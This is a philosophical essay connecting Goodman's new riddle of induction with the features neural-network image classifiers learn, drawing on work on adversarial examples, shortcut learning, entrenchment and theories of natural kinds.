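# Goodman's new riddle of induction and the features that neural networks learn

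## The riddle, and how it arises for neural networks

Induction is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the new riddle of induction in 1946 and gave it its best-known form in his book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He showed that the same observations support contradictory predictions, depending on which predicates (descriptions such as "is green") one extends to new cases. He called a predicate *projectible* if its observed instances support predictions about further cases, and he asked what distinguishes projectible predicates from others. The question arises again for artificial neural networks, programs that learn to label images or other data from large numbers of examples, because they often predict well from patterns that people cannot see.

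Suppose that every emerald anyone has examined is green. Most people would conclude that all emeralds are green, and would expect the next one to be green too. Now let *t* be a future time, say the first day of 2040. A thing is *grue* if it is green and someone examines it before *t*, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before *t*. A thing is *bleen* if it is blue and someone examines it before *t*, or if it is green and nobody examines it before *t*. Every emerald examined so far is green and was examined before *t*, so it is also grue.

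Speaks (2006), in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, compares the two resulting arguments. One has a thousand premises, from "emerald 1 is green" to "emerald 1000 is green", and concludes that all emeralds are green. The other replaces "green" with "grue" throughout. It has the same form, and the same thousand stones make its premises true. Yet the conclusions conflict over every emerald that nobody examines before *t*, since the first implies that it is green and the second that it is blue. If a generalisation gains support from its instances, which seems a natural first rule of induction, then a thousand green emeralds are as good a reason to expect one of these emeralds to be blue as to expect it to be green. Nobody believes this, but the difficulty is to find a fault in the second argument that is not equally a fault in the first.

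The definition does not require any stone to change colour. If all emeralds are grue, then those that miners dig up after *t* are blue and were already blue underground. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) uses a looser wording, common in retellings, on which grue means green before *t* or blue after it. That wording suggests a colour change, so a critic could object that emeralds do not turn blue overnight. The objection does not apply to Goodman's version, which concerns different stones rather than one stone at different times.

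Goodman's riddle is new in contrast to an older problem, which David Hume raised in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). Hume asked what reasoning takes people from observed cases to unobserved ones. The bread a person has eaten so far has been nourishing, but it does not follow that other bread of the same colour and consistency will be. The inference also needs the principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, calls this the Uniformity Principle and reconstructs Hume's case against it as a dilemma. Pure reasoning cannot establish the principle, because we can suppose without contradiction that the course of nature changes. Experience cannot establish it either, because every argument from experience already assumes that the future will be like the past, so the argument would be circular. Hume concluded that custom, not reason,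 leads people to expect the future to resemble the past.

Goodman did not try to refute this. As Speaks explains, he thought induction needs no more justification than deduction has. People justify a deductive inference by showing that it follows the rules of logic, and they justify those rules by showing that the rules agree with the inferences people accept on reflection. Goodman considered this circle virtuous. The remaining task was to write down the rules of good inductive practice, and the grue example shows how hard that is.

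Even if we grant Hume's missing principle, that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, it is still unclear in what respect they do. If emeralds first observed after *t* are like the earlier ones in being green, they are unlike them in being grue, and vice versa. The principle therefore yields no prediction about them until we specify which respects count. Hume asked why we may project any regularity at all, while Goodman asked which regularities we may project, given that we are going to project some. In *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, Scorzato (2025) considers the new riddle more disturbing than Hume's, because people can perhaps live without a guarantee about the future, but here they cannot explain their own assumptions.

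### Two repairs that fail

The natural suspicion is that something is wrong with the word "grue". It mentions a date, and laws of nature do not normally mention dates, so perhaps a rule of induction should exclude any predicate that refers to a particular time. Alternatively, "grue" looks like a compound that someone has assembled from "green" and "blue", so perhaps the rule should exclude predicates that need other predicates to define them. Both proposals depend on taking "green" and "blue" as the starting point. Someone who instead starts from "grue" and "bleen" can define the ordinary colour words by the same recipe:

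| Word | Applies to a thing examined before *t* if it is | Applies to any other thing if it is |
|---|---|---|
| grue | green | blue |
| bleen | blue | green |
| green | grue | bleen |
| blue | bleen | grue |

The third line follows from the definitions of grue and bleen. A green thing is grue if someone examines it before *t* and bleen if nobody does. These two cases cover all the green things and nothing else.

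Speaks points out that the ban on dates fails on either of two readings. If it excludes only words that explicitly refer to a time, it does not exclude "grue", which a community of speakers could learn as a basic word. If it excludes every word that *can* be defined in terms that include a time, it excludes "green" too, as the third line of the table shows, and, by the same method, every other predicate. The ban on defined predicates fails for a similar reason. Whether a predicate is basic or compound depends on the vocabulary one began with, and a speaker brought up on "grue" and "bleen" would regard "green" as the artificial word, whose definition switches at *t*.

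In *Goodman's New Riddle of Induction Explained in Words of One Syllable*, Neth finds it hard to say, without assuming the answer, that green things are really alike while grue things from before and after *t* differ in colour. Green things are all green, but grue things are also all grue. Neth adds that any satisfactory answer must rest on grounds that people used to "grue" could not use to show that *they* are right. The two repairs above do not meet this condition. Goodman's own answer appealed to entrenchment, or how often people have actually used a predicate in past predictions. Others have looked for the difference in the structure of the world or in the simplicity of hypotheses. According to Scorzato, no solution is widely accepted seventy years after Goodman's book.

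The problem also arises without invented words. Scorzato observes that scientists face it in ordinary laboratory work whenever they wonder if an instrument was malfunctioning on a particular day. By supposing enough such malfunctions, one can make almost any theory fit almost any data. Scientists dismiss most of these suppositions without testing them, and could test only a tiny fraction, so they must be relying on some standard besides agreement with the evidence.

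### Two classifiers with the same training record

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to each input, such as "cat" or "dog" to each photograph. Training a neural network means adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its labels match those people have given to a set of training images. For any classifier that labels every training image correctly, we can define a second that gives the same labels to those images and the opposite label to every other image. Both fit the training data, but they disagree about every new photograph. The second classifier has the same structure as Goodman's "grue", with "in the training set" in place of "examined before *t*".

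Engineers usually hold back some of the images and test the network on them after training. The test rules out this particular rival, but the problem remains, because one can define a third classifier that switches its labels only on images outside both the training and test sets. Testing adds to the observed cases, but the riddle arises for any inference beyond them.

Less contrived rivals of this kind also turn up when neural networks are trained. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a toy collection of images of stars and moons. At least three rules label every image correctly. One uses the object's shape, another uses the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller than the stars), and a third uses the object's position, which happens to correlate with its type. Held-out images from the same source cannot separate the rules, because the objects' size and position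 follow the same pattern there. The pixel-counting rule would fail on images in which the objects vary randomly in size. People shown the original images typically sort them by shape. A simple network, in which every unit in a layer receives input from every unit in the layer before, learned to sort them by position.

Unlike grue in the emerald example, position is an ordinary predicate, easy to state in any language and not assembled from unrelated parts. It fails because its link to the label holds in one collection of images but not in another. Machine-learning researchers call such a difference between the training data and later data a distribution shift. So a predicate can fail on new cases without resembling grue, and a ban on artificial-looking predicates, even if someone could formulate one, would not have prevented this failure.

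The network in the toy example chooses predictably, but *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documents less predictable cases. In the paper's terminology, a training procedure is *underspecified* if many distinct settings of the weights do equally well on held-out data of the same kind, even when the training data and the design of the model stay fixed. Arbitrary choices in training that make no difference to the test score can then make a substantial difference in a new setting. Training data that favoured a bad rule would not be enough to explain this, because two identically trained networks should then show the same defects. A procedure that selects only by test score returns an arbitrary one of the classifiers that pass.

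Yet trained networks label most new images correctly, which they would not do if they were drawn at random from all the functions that fit their training data. Something in the networks or their training must favour some of these functions over others. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) surveys computer scientists' explanations, most of which appeal to a preference for simpler models, and concludes that the question is far from settled.

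### Useful features and robust features

Asking Goodman's question about neural networks requires a counterpart to his predicates, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) provides one. The paper considers pairs of images $x$ and labels $y$ drawn from a data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, where $y$ is $+1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other. A *feature* is any function $f$ from images to real numbers. It could measure how furry the animal in a picture looks, or it could be a weighted sum of ten thousand pixel values that corresponds to nothing a person would notice. For convenience, the paper scales every feature to have mean zero and variance one over $\mathcal{D}$.

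A feature is *$\rho$-useful*, for a positive number $\rho$, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]\;\ge\;\rho .$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the distribution. The product $y\cdot f(x)$ is positive when the feature has the same sign as the label and negative when it has the opposite sign, so the formula requires the feature to point towards the right label on average. A useful feature is *$\gamma$-robustly useful* if this remains true when an attacker may alter each image in the most damaging permitted way:

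$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\;\ge\;\gamma .$$

Here $\delta$ is a change to the image, $\Delta(x)$ is the set of changes the attacker may make, and "inf" is the lowest value the product can reach under those changes. A *useful, non-robust feature* satisfies the first condition for some $\rho$ clearly above zero but not the second for any $\gamma \geq 0$. It is correlated with the label in unaltered images, but the attacker can reverse that correlation.

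Suppose dogs have the label $+1$ and cats $-1$, in equal numbers, and a feature that is always $+1$ or $-1$ matches the label in 90 images out of 100. The product of feature and label is then $+1$ ninety times and $-1$ ten times, so its average is 0.8. If the permitted changes let the attacker flip the feature in only five of the ninety images where it matched, the average falls to 0.7, and the feature is robust. If the attacker can flip it in all ninety, the average falls to $-1$. The feature is equally useful in both cases, and no one could tell them apart from unaltered images alone.

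Ordinary training ignores the difference too. Ilyas and colleagues model a classifier as a weighted sum of features plus a constant, with the sign of the total determining the label. Training strengthens the correlation between this total and the correct label, so a feature counts only according to its usefulness in predicting the label. A tail or a pair of ears has no advantage over any other pattern that predicts equally well.

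Whether a feature is useful under the first formula depends on the distribution, so a useful feature need not be projectible. Position, for example, was useful in the images of stars and moons. The second formula depends on which changes are permitted, and researchers generally permit only changes too small for a person to notice. Ilyas and colleagues accordingly describe non-robust features as brittle and hence incomprehensible to humans, and Buckner treats incomprehensibility as what the term means. But the formula does not require non-robust features to be incomprehensible. Suppose every dog photograph in a collection had a faint watermark and no cat photograph did. An attacker could remove the watermark from the dogs and add it to the cats with tiny changes to pixel values, so it would be non-robust, but anyone who turned up the contrast could see it and say what it was.

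The formal definition is also broader than the intuitive idea because, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge, a useful robust feature combined with a useless non-robust one could satisfy it. Such a combination would be *gerrymandered*, or stitched together from unrelated conditions, as grue seems to be. They argue that their experiments, in which networks learned from non-robust features alone, rule out such combinations for the features they found.

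Researchers have carried out attacks like the one in the second formula. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed slightly, usually imperceptibly, so that a network gives it another label. The best-known one comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy. They started with a photograph of a panda that the image-recognition network GoogLeNet labelled correctly. For each pixel value, they calculated whether a small increase or decrease would raise the network's error, and then moved the value in that direction by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit in an ordinary 8-bit image file. The picture looks unchanged to a human, but the network, as Buckner recounts, labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

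Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect as the sum of many small changes. Suppose a classifier computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights of average size $m$. If each input changes by $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the sum, the sum rises by $\epsilon m n$. With 150,000 inputs and an average weight of 0.01, a change of 0.007 in each input raises the sum by 10.5, which may well be enough to change the label. Deep networks are not linear, but on this account they are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen.

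A person and GoogLeNet are like the two classifiers above, since they agree about the original photograph and disagree about the altered one. Goodfellow and colleagues took this disagreement to show that networks had not learned the concepts behind the labels, and compared what the networks had learned to "a Potemkin village". Ilyas and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite, that the alteration often works because it changes features that do predict the labels of normal images. The panda example alone is not enough to decide between these views. Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples may not involve non-robust features, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls those that only exploit a blind spot in one particular set of weights "adversarial bugs".

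Buckner connected this dispute with Goodman's riddle. A network that predicts well from features no person can perceive makes it harder to assume that the predicates humans find natural are the ones fit for induction. That assumption was easier to make when humans were the only accomplished predictors. This leaves Goodman's question of what makes a feature projectible, if agreement with the observed cases is not enough. It also raises the question of whether non-robust features are projectible. Ilyas and colleagues regard them as valuable signals in the data, while Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, regard them as shortcuts that help one training method but are of little use to others.

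## The view that human practice and perception decide

Goodman's own answer, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, was that people have used "green" in a great many predictions and "grue" in almost none. In Goodman's sense, people *project* a hypothesis when they adopt it after checking some of its instances and before checking the rest. A predicate is *entrenched* to the degree that people have projected hypotheses containing it. Strictly, entrenchment belongs to the class of things a word picks out. The French *vert* applies to the same things as "green", so predictions in French about what is *vert* add to the entrenchment of "green". A newly coined word can therefore be well entrenched if people have often projected the same class under another name. If people seldom make predictions with a word, it can be poorly entrenched even when it is familiar.

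Goodman combined this measure with a rule for eliminating hypotheses. The rule covers only hypotheses that have some confirmed instances, no known counterexample and some cases left to check. If two of these conflict, we discard the one with the less entrenched predicates, unless the other conflicts with a hypothesis that is better entrenched still. A hypothesis is projectible once we have discarded all its rivals in this way. If the rule eliminates neither of two conflicting hypotheses, we may not project either.

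Suppose again that a thousand emeralds have turned out to be green. The rule applies to both the green and grue hypotheses, since each has confirmed instances, no counterexample and emeralds still to check, and they conflict over the emeralds that nobody examines before *t*. Both contain "emerald", so we only need to compare "green" with "grue". People have projected "green" of grass, leaves and unripe fruit for thousands of years, while hardly anyone outside philosophy has used "grue". We therefore discard the grue hypothesis.

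People who projected "green" were not also projecting "grue", even though everything they had checked was both. Goodman counted the hypotheses that people adopted, and these concerned the class of green things, which differs from the class of grue things. Counting successful predictions instead would not have helped, because before *t* a prediction that something is grue comes true exactly when the prediction that it is green does.

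Goodman denied that people were remarkably lucky to have entrenched the right predicates, because he thought entrenchment is what makes predicates right. This reply leads to a kind of relativism. Hatef (2024), in *Projectibility and Science*, points out that whether an induction is proper then depends on the language in which someone makes it, which casts doubt on the reliability of inductive knowledge. If a community had projected "grue" for centuries, the same rule would require its members to discard "all emeralds are green".

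### Old mistakes and new predicates

The main objection to Goodman's answer is that past usage is a fact about people, and emeralds need not conform to it. Some long-used predicates have proved misleading. In *Qualities, Universals, Kinds, and the New Riddle of Induction*, Burke asks how we can be sure that science and common sense do not contain subtler relatives of "grue", citing the old belief that whales are fish. People who believed this relied on too narrow a range of observable features, a limitation Burke compares to the restriction to things examined before *t*. Medieval astronomers also gathered evidence over a long period for a system of celestial spheres and epicycles (small circles that carried the planets along larger ones). Burke suggests that without telescopes there might have been no reliable way to refute it.

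Goodman's rule gives some protection here, since a single known counterexample eliminates a hypothesis however well entrenched its predicates are. If "fish" includes whales, then "all fish have gills" fails as soon as someone dissects a whale. But until someone makes such an observation, the rule favours the established predicate over any better one that conflicts with it.

A related objection is that new sciences need new predicates, which have no record of use in past predictions. Goodman replied that a new predicate can inherit entrenchment from related ones. When William Crookes discovered thallium in 1861, nobody had yet made predictions about it. But chemists had often projected hypotheses about chemical elements, for instance that all pure samples of an element melt at the same temperature. "Chemical element" applies to thallium as a class, as it does to gold and sulphur, so in Goodman's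 terms it is a *parent* of "thallium", which inherits some of its entrenchment. Chemists who found that one pure sample melted at about 304°C therefore had good reason to expect the same of the next. A predicate that covered thallium examined before *t* and sulphur examined later would not have this parent, because the class it picks out is not an element.

This seems to me a good reply for predicates related to well-entrenched ones, as most new scientific terms are, but it helps less with a predicate that resembles nothing people have projected before.

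### A feature without a name

Suppose a feature *f* is positive on most photographs of dogs and negative on most photographs of cats, but has no name and cannot be perceived by anyone. Goodman's rule does not directly apply to *f*, because the rule concerns generalisations without known exceptions and *f* only tends to match the label. The natural extension is to compare predictions about particular images and prefer the one that rests on the better entrenched predicate.

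The lack of a record does not by itself disqualify *f*, since Goodman eliminated only hypotheses that conflict with better-entrenched ones. On an ordinary photograph of a dog, *f* and the visible snout support the same prediction. But *f* conflicts with the visible features on an adversarial example, such as a photograph of a cat that someone has altered imperceptibly to make *f* positive. Here "has a cat's face" is far better entrenched than *f*, so we should predict, correctly, that the photograph shows a cat. If *f* were instead a feature of medical scans in which doctors could see nothing relevant, there might be no entrenched predicate for it to conflict with.

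But *f* always has other rivals. Define *f\** as equal to *f* on every image that someone examines before *t*, and to −*f* on every other image. So far *f\** has predicted as well as *f*, but the two give opposite predictions about the other images. If neither is entrenched, we may not project either. Goodman's answer worked for "green" because people had a history of using "green" in predictions and had none of using "grue", and there is no such difference between *f* and *f\**.

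Inheritance might favor *f* over *f\**. Suppose *f* is a weighted sum of pixel values. Statisticians have made many predictions from weighted sums, so *f* has a parent of sorts. The value of *f\** also depends on when someone examines the image, so *f\** does not have the same parent. However, every other weighted sum of the pixels inherits as much entrenchment as *f*, including sums that fit the existing photographs by accident and will fail on new ones. Inheritance may therefore exclude rivals that depend on a date, but it does not determine which ordinary formula to trust.

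### Whether use inside networks counts

One could try to supply the missing history by counting networks' predictions. Goodman attached entrenchment to classes rather than words, so *f* may not need a name. A widely used network may label more images in a month than any person sees in a lifetime. If *f* contributes to those labels, it would soon have been used in more predictions than many scientific terms have.

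Goodman, though, was trying to describe a practice that people already accept and correct on reflection. *Goodman and the Project of a Constructional Definition of "Valid Induction"* argues that psychologists could not settle the riddle by discovering which classes people prefer to project, because a definition of valid induction must preserve existing inductive practice as far as possible, and so cannot do without entrenchment. Findings about which classes networks tend to project seem even further from settling the riddle, since networks do not take part in the practice that Goodman wanted to describe.

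People project predicates when they act on a network's output. A doctor who relies on a program to flag suspicious scans is projecting the predicate "scan that the program flags", which can become entrenched like any other. But the program uses many features together to flag a scan. The scans on which a single feature *f* is positive form a different class from the scans it flags, so *f* does not acquire the output's record of past projections.

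Even if we set this aside and count every use inside a network, a grue-like feature could have as good a record of correct predictions as an ordinary one. An ordinary image classifier could not compute *f\**, because its output depends only on the pixels, which do not reveal when anyone examines the image. But a feature can be grue-like without involving a date. Let *g* equal *f* on photographs taken on land and −*f* on photographs taken underwater. A large enough network could compute *g*, at least approximately, from visible differences between the two settings. As long as nobody gives it underwater photographs, *g* will take part in as many correct predictions as *f* would have. The position of the stars and moons in the toy collection of images had a perfect record of this kind.

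Requiring a record of success does not exclude *g*, which has so far been as successful as *f*. A longer record would not help if it were collected under the same conditions. A company could multiply the use of a network's features a millionfold by installing it on a million phones, without anyone learning how those features behave underwater. Two networks from the same training procedure could also build up equal records for *f* and *g*, and Goodman's rule would then permit us to project neither. We could require success under changed conditions, or argue that networks have a built-in preference for features like *f*. Either proposal may be reasonable, but the changed conditions or the preference would then be our reason for choosing *f* over *g*, and the amount of past use would be more or less irrelevant.

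### Quine's appeal to evolution

The American philosopher W. V. Quine looked for the difference in human perception instead of language. In "Natural Kinds" (1969), he argued that nobody could learn anything without an innate sense of which things are more alike than others. A child who has learned to respond to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. If all stimuli seemed equally similar, the child could not form the habit. Quine connected this with Goodman's riddle through the idea of a kind. He took a projectible predicate to be true of all and only the things of a kind, and he explained kinds in terms of similarity. We expect the next emerald to be green because a green emerald seems more like the earlier ones than a blue one does.

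This describes what people expect but doesn't explain why their expectations should be reliable. Quine's answer was natural selection. Animals whose sense of similarity led them to expect the wrong things tended to die before they could reproduce, so the survivors' sense of similarity probably follows properties that are useful for prediction. He knew this was circular, since the theory of evolution itself rests on induction, but he accepted that because he thought philosophers have no standpoint outside science from which to justify it.

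I think a more specific difficulty is that selection before *t* could not have favored grouping things by green over grouping them by grue. With *t* still in the future, animals that grouped things by grue would have eaten the same leaves and avoided the same unripe fruit as our ancestors, and would have survived just as well. To conclude that our sense of similarity will keep working after *t*, we have to assume that its past success supports projecting "reliable" and not "reliable until *t*". Evolution therefore gives us grounds to trust our innate groupings only if we already reject grue-like hypotheses about evolution. Quine could accept this, since he never claimed to argue from outside science, but his answer then does not meet Neth's condition that grue-speakers should be unable to use the same grounds.

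Within these limits, the argument does not support *f*. Two photographs that differ only in *f* look the same to us, so our ancestors cannot have survived by telling them apart. Buckner therefore calls non-robust features non-natural in Quine's sense. Some experiments suggest that the boundary is less sharp than this implies. As Buckner recounts, Elsayed and colleagues fooled people with slightly altered images when they limited the viewing time. Zhou and Firestone showed people various types of adversarial examples and asked them to pick the label a computer would give, and the participants did much better than chance. The human sense of similarity may therefore include at least some of the features that mislead networks, even if people do not normally rely on those features.

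A lack of evolutionary support is not evidence against a feature, because selection could favour only distinctions that our ancestors could sense and that affected their survival. Many animals have four types of colour-detecting cell, where most people have three, and see marked differences between things that look alike to us. Quine's argument gives those animals as much reason to trust their groupings as it gives us to trust ours, so it cannot show that the human groupings are the only good ones.

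### Outgrowing the innate sense of similarity

In a passage from his essay that appears in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine says that people revise their innate sense of similarity as they grow up and eventually adopt standards that come from scientific theory. By these standards, things are similar to the degree that they are interchangeable parts of what he called "the cosmic machine revealed by science". A marsupial mouse looks more like an ordinary mouse than like a kangaroo, but zoologists group it with the kangaroo. Quine expected scientists in mature fields to gradually discard the general notion of similarity, as chemists do when they explain why a substance dissolves by describing its molecules instead of comparing it with other things that dissolve.

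Colour was one of Quine's examples of what science leaves behind. He called it "king in our innate quality space, but undistinguished in cosmic circles", and *Simple Colours* (2009) remarks that most philosophers would agree with at least the second half. This makes it hard to use Quine to defend human predicates as such, because "green" is the predicate we need to defend in the riddle. Its advantage over "grue" is at most that it is a good enough guide for creatures like us to start from, since it does not belong to the final vocabulary of physics.

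If mature science need not respect human perception, *f* is not unfit for induction merely because nobody can perceive it. To that extent I think the concession admits non-human features, as Buckner also argues. But Quine replaced the innate standard with a demanding one. Photographs on which *f* is positive would have to be alike in some respect that figures in a successful theory, and predicting labels in one collection of photographs falls well short of that.

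Another question is how anyone could get from the innate standard to the theoretical one. Hatef notes that science is inductive, so scientists must separate projectible predicates from others before they can learn from science which ones are projectible. On Quine's account, they begin with groupings they inherited through evolution and use the resulting predictions to correct those groupings. A network need not begin with the same groupings, but people still judge its success by labels such as "dog" and "cat", which they assigned by looking. Human perception therefore remains part of the test even when people cannot see the feature being tested.

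Temperature is an encouraging precedent for accepting properties that people cannot perceive. In Burke's account, people begin with a bodily sense of warmth and cold, then measure degrees of heat with thermometers, and eventually determine temperature indirectly, from colours, pressures or electrical potentials, where thermometers cannot be used. Early thermometers had to agree roughly with what people felt, but nobody now thinks that a temperature is unreal because it is too high or too low to feel. This is because temperature is connected with pressure, volume and energy, whether or not anyone feels the heat. A non-robust feature could in principle gain the same standing, but it would need connections to something besides the labels it helps to predict.

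## The view that kinds in the world decide

Many philosophers think that facts about the world make a predicate fit for induction, and that past use and human perception are at most evidence of those facts. On this view, we may project "copper" because samples of copper are alike, and would be alike even if nobody had ever classified them. A *natural kind* is a grouping that reflects structure in the world and not only the interests of those who classify. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* lists particles, chemical elements and species as standard examples, and contrasts them with "footwear under $100", which reflects a shopper's budget. "Natural" describes the grouping, not its members, so an element that exists only in laboratories can be a natural kind.

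To see what this view implies for a learned feature, let *f* be the average difference in brightness between neighbouring pixels. Suppose *f* is slightly higher in a collection's photographs of dogs than in its photographs of cats. People can't see the difference, but a network uses it to predict the label "dog". Perhaps dogs' fur scatters light in a way that raises *f*. Or perhaps most of the dog owners used one model of phone, whose software sharpens every photograph a little. Within the collection, *f* predicts the label equally well in both cases, even on held-out images. But if the phone is responsible, *f* will stop predicting the label once cat owners use the same model.

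### Natural properties

David Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, counted any class of possible things, however miscellaneous, as a property, so any two things share infinitely many properties even if they are nothing alike. He concluded that we also need to recognise a small minority of *natural* properties. Things that share a natural property resemble one another, and natural properties are the ones relevant to what things can cause. He thought naturalness comes in degrees, and he denied that people make a property natural by taking an interest in it. If he is right, a community that had always projected "grue" would be mistaken about which emeralds are alike, even though under Goodman's rule its members should keep projecting it.

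As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* explains, Lewis later counted a property as more natural the shorter and simpler its definition in terms of the perfectly natural properties. These would together suffice to describe the world completely, and he expected physics to identify them. Grue should then be less natural than green, since its definition mentions green and adds a date and another colour. But Theodore Sider objected that colours may have only infinitely long definitions in the vocabulary of physics, in which case green and grue would be equally natural.

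The measure works better for *f* than for green. The definition of *f* is short when given in terms of the brightness of each pixel, which physicists can define in terms of light. The rival feature *f\**, which reverses the sign of *f* on images that nobody examines before *t*, needs the same definition plus a clause about examination. Lewis made a similar comparison between addition and "quaddition", an invented operation that gives the same results as addition for small numbers and always gives 5 for large ones. He called quaddition "worse by a disjunction". His account therefore gives us a reason to prefer *f* to *f\**, which entrenchment could not do because neither feature has a history of use.

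However, *f* has the same definition whether the fur or the phone causes the texture, so we cannot use the definition's length to decide whether to trust *f* on new photographs. A defender of Lewis could reply that we should assess the property of the animal or phone that produces the texture, not the statistic itself. This seems right, but then we need to know the cause before we can apply the test.

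The most natural properties may not be the most projectible. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* uses separate names for properties that are natural in the metaphysician's sense and properties that are rational to project. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, being electrically charged is arguably much more natural than being green, but it is not obvious that we would need to examine fewer emeralds to establish that all emeralds are charged than to establish that all are green.

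Lewis's test does not mention human perception, but it is hard to apply without perception because nobody yet has a list of the perfectly natural properties. Pruss (2021) therefore suggests measuring complexity from the properties that are natural "for us", meaning the directly observable ones, when we decide what to project. Green then counts as much simpler than grue, however messy its physical definition. But a snout also counts as simpler than *f*, since people can see snouts but have to calculate *f*. Pruss accepts that developed sciences need a more complicated account. Still, on his proposal a creature with different senses would start from different properties, and Lewis wanted to avoid that dependence.

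### Clusters that a mechanism holds together

The American philosopher Richard Boyd looked for kinds at a higher level than fundamental physics, in sciences such as biology, where strict definitions tend to fail. Probably no single trait belongs to all tigers and only to tigers, but stripes, a diet of meat and a certain way of hunting usually occur together. According to Boyd, a natural kind is a cluster of properties that mechanisms keep together (Valero 2023, *Bare Projectibilism and Natural Kinds*). For a species, these mechanisms include interbreeding, common descent and the pressures of a shared environment. An individual may lack some of the properties, as an albino tiger does, and still belong to the kind. Ward, in *William Whewell, Cluster Theorist of Kinds*, traces the general idea of kinds as clusters to the nineteenth century.

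On Boyd's account, projection from known tigers to unknown ones tends to succeed because the same mechanisms produce the cluster of properties in both. To judge *f*, we would ask whether such a mechanism connects the texture with the other properties of dogs. If the fur causes the texture, then the texture is a sign of membership in the cluster, because the genes and developmental processes that give dogs their coats also contribute to their teeth and body shape.

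If the phone is responsible, there is still a mechanism, because its software may produce the texture together with a characteristic colour balance. But these properties cluster in photographs from that phone, and they are connected with dogs only through the buying habits of the people who contributed to the collection.

An investigator could test which of these is true by photographing the same dogs with several phones, and by photographing cats and furniture with the suspect phone. More photographs from the same source would not settle the question. A program can calculate *f*, so no one needs to see the texture. Boyd's test therefore requires knowledge of causes, but we can get that knowledge without perceiving the feature.

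Critics doubt that a mechanism of this kind is necessary or sufficient for a natural kind, and *Natural Kindness* (Slater 2015) raises both worries. Electrons all have the same charge, mass and spin, but nothing seems to keep these properties together as natural selection and interbreeding do for a species. The phone suggests that a mechanism is not sufficient, since the software reliably produces a cluster that few people would call a natural kind.

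Slater proposed requiring only that the cluster be stable. In an example that Valero recounts, Peg, Ralph and Quinn enjoy one another's company, so anyone who spots one of them at the mall can expect to find the other two. Manolo Martínez changed the example to put the three in a tense love triangle. Seeing one of them is then no guide to whether the others are there, but seeing two together is a good sign that the third is absent. Martínez argued that some scientific categories work like this, for instance where the effect of one gene depends on another. Neural networks can learn such combinations too. A texture might indicate a dog only in photographs with a blurred background, and someone who tested the texture alone would conclude that it was useless.

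### Projectibility and nothing more

Valero responds to these disputes more radically, by dropping the extra conditions that philosophers have put on natural kinds, such as an essence or a mechanism. Each condition seems to exclude some category that scientists legitimately use, so he instead identifies a kind's naturalness with its degree of projectibility. A category is more projectible if it supports a greater *variety* of generalisations, or if those generalisations are more *robust*, meaning that they have fewer exceptions and hold in a wider range of circumstances. For example, "electron" supports few generalisations, but they hold everywhere, while "tiger" supports many that have exceptions, and "discovered on a Tuesday" supports hardly any.

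Naturalness is a matter of degree for Valero, so the old category of fish, which included whales, can count as somewhat natural. It still lets us predict that a member needs water to survive. The modern category of cold-blooded vertebrates with gills is more natural because it lets us predict more.

Valero also distinguishes the inductions a category supports from what people have learned about it. Quayshawn Spencer had objected that element 117, tennessine, is surely a natural kind but supports few inductions, because chemists had made only six atoms of it and each lasted less than a second. Valero replies that models predict many of its properties, including a melting point between 350 and 550°C. The atoms' short lives make these properties hard to measure, but they do not make the category less projectible. By the same reasoning, people's inability to see *f* does not make it less projectible.

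Valero's test for *f* is therefore how many generalisations it supports and how reliable they are. If fur causes the texture, *f* should predict "dog" across many cameras and might also predict something about the coat. If the phone causes it, *f* predicts "dog" only in collections with the same quirk, although it may predict very well which phone took the picture. The same feature can be projectible for one label and not for another. We can apply the definition without knowing the cause, as long as we know what happens on other photographs.

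The definition does not help us choose between *f* and *f\**, because they have the same record up to *t*. It implies that whichever keeps working after *t* is the more natural, and nobody can check that yet.

Counting generalisations raises a further problem. Suppose a thing is a *ticopper* if someone examines it before *t* and it is a tiger, or if nobody does and it is made of copper. Suppose a thing is *strictive* if someone examines it before *t* and it is striped, or if nobody does and it conducts electricity. If tigers are striped and copper conducts electricity, then ticoppers are strictive. Pairing other facts about tigers with other facts about copper would produce many more truths about ticoppers. So "ticopper" looks as projectible as an ordinary category unless we exclude predicates like "strictive", and defining naturalness as projectibility gives us no reason to exclude them.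 Lewis's natural properties would provide a reason, but Valero wanted to avoid such metaphysical commitments.

### The charge of circularity

People who believe in natural kinds often say that we can project from one sample of copper to the next because copper is a natural kind. But much of our evidence that copper is a natural kind is that such projections succeed. If we identify kinds by their projectibility and then use them to explain projectibility, we seem to have explained nothing.

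Valero's account avoids the circle, but it no longer explains why a category is projectible. If naturalness is projectibility, it cannot also be the reason for it, and we have to look for a separate reason in each case. Boyd can answer the charge of circularity more directly, because we can investigate a mechanism on its own. The Internet Encyclopedia article describes how each copper atom has one outer electron that does not stay attached to it. These electrons form a cloud that spreads through the metal and can carry a current. Physicists can study this structure without counting the copper wires that have conducted electricity, so their explanation of why the next wire will conduct it is not circular. Similarly, someone could examine a dog's hair under a microscope, or read the phone's software, without checking how often *f* has predicted the right label.

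This view still involves a wider circularity, as Quine's did. Physicists learned about electrons by induction, so knowledge of mechanisms can correct an existing practice of induction but could not start one.

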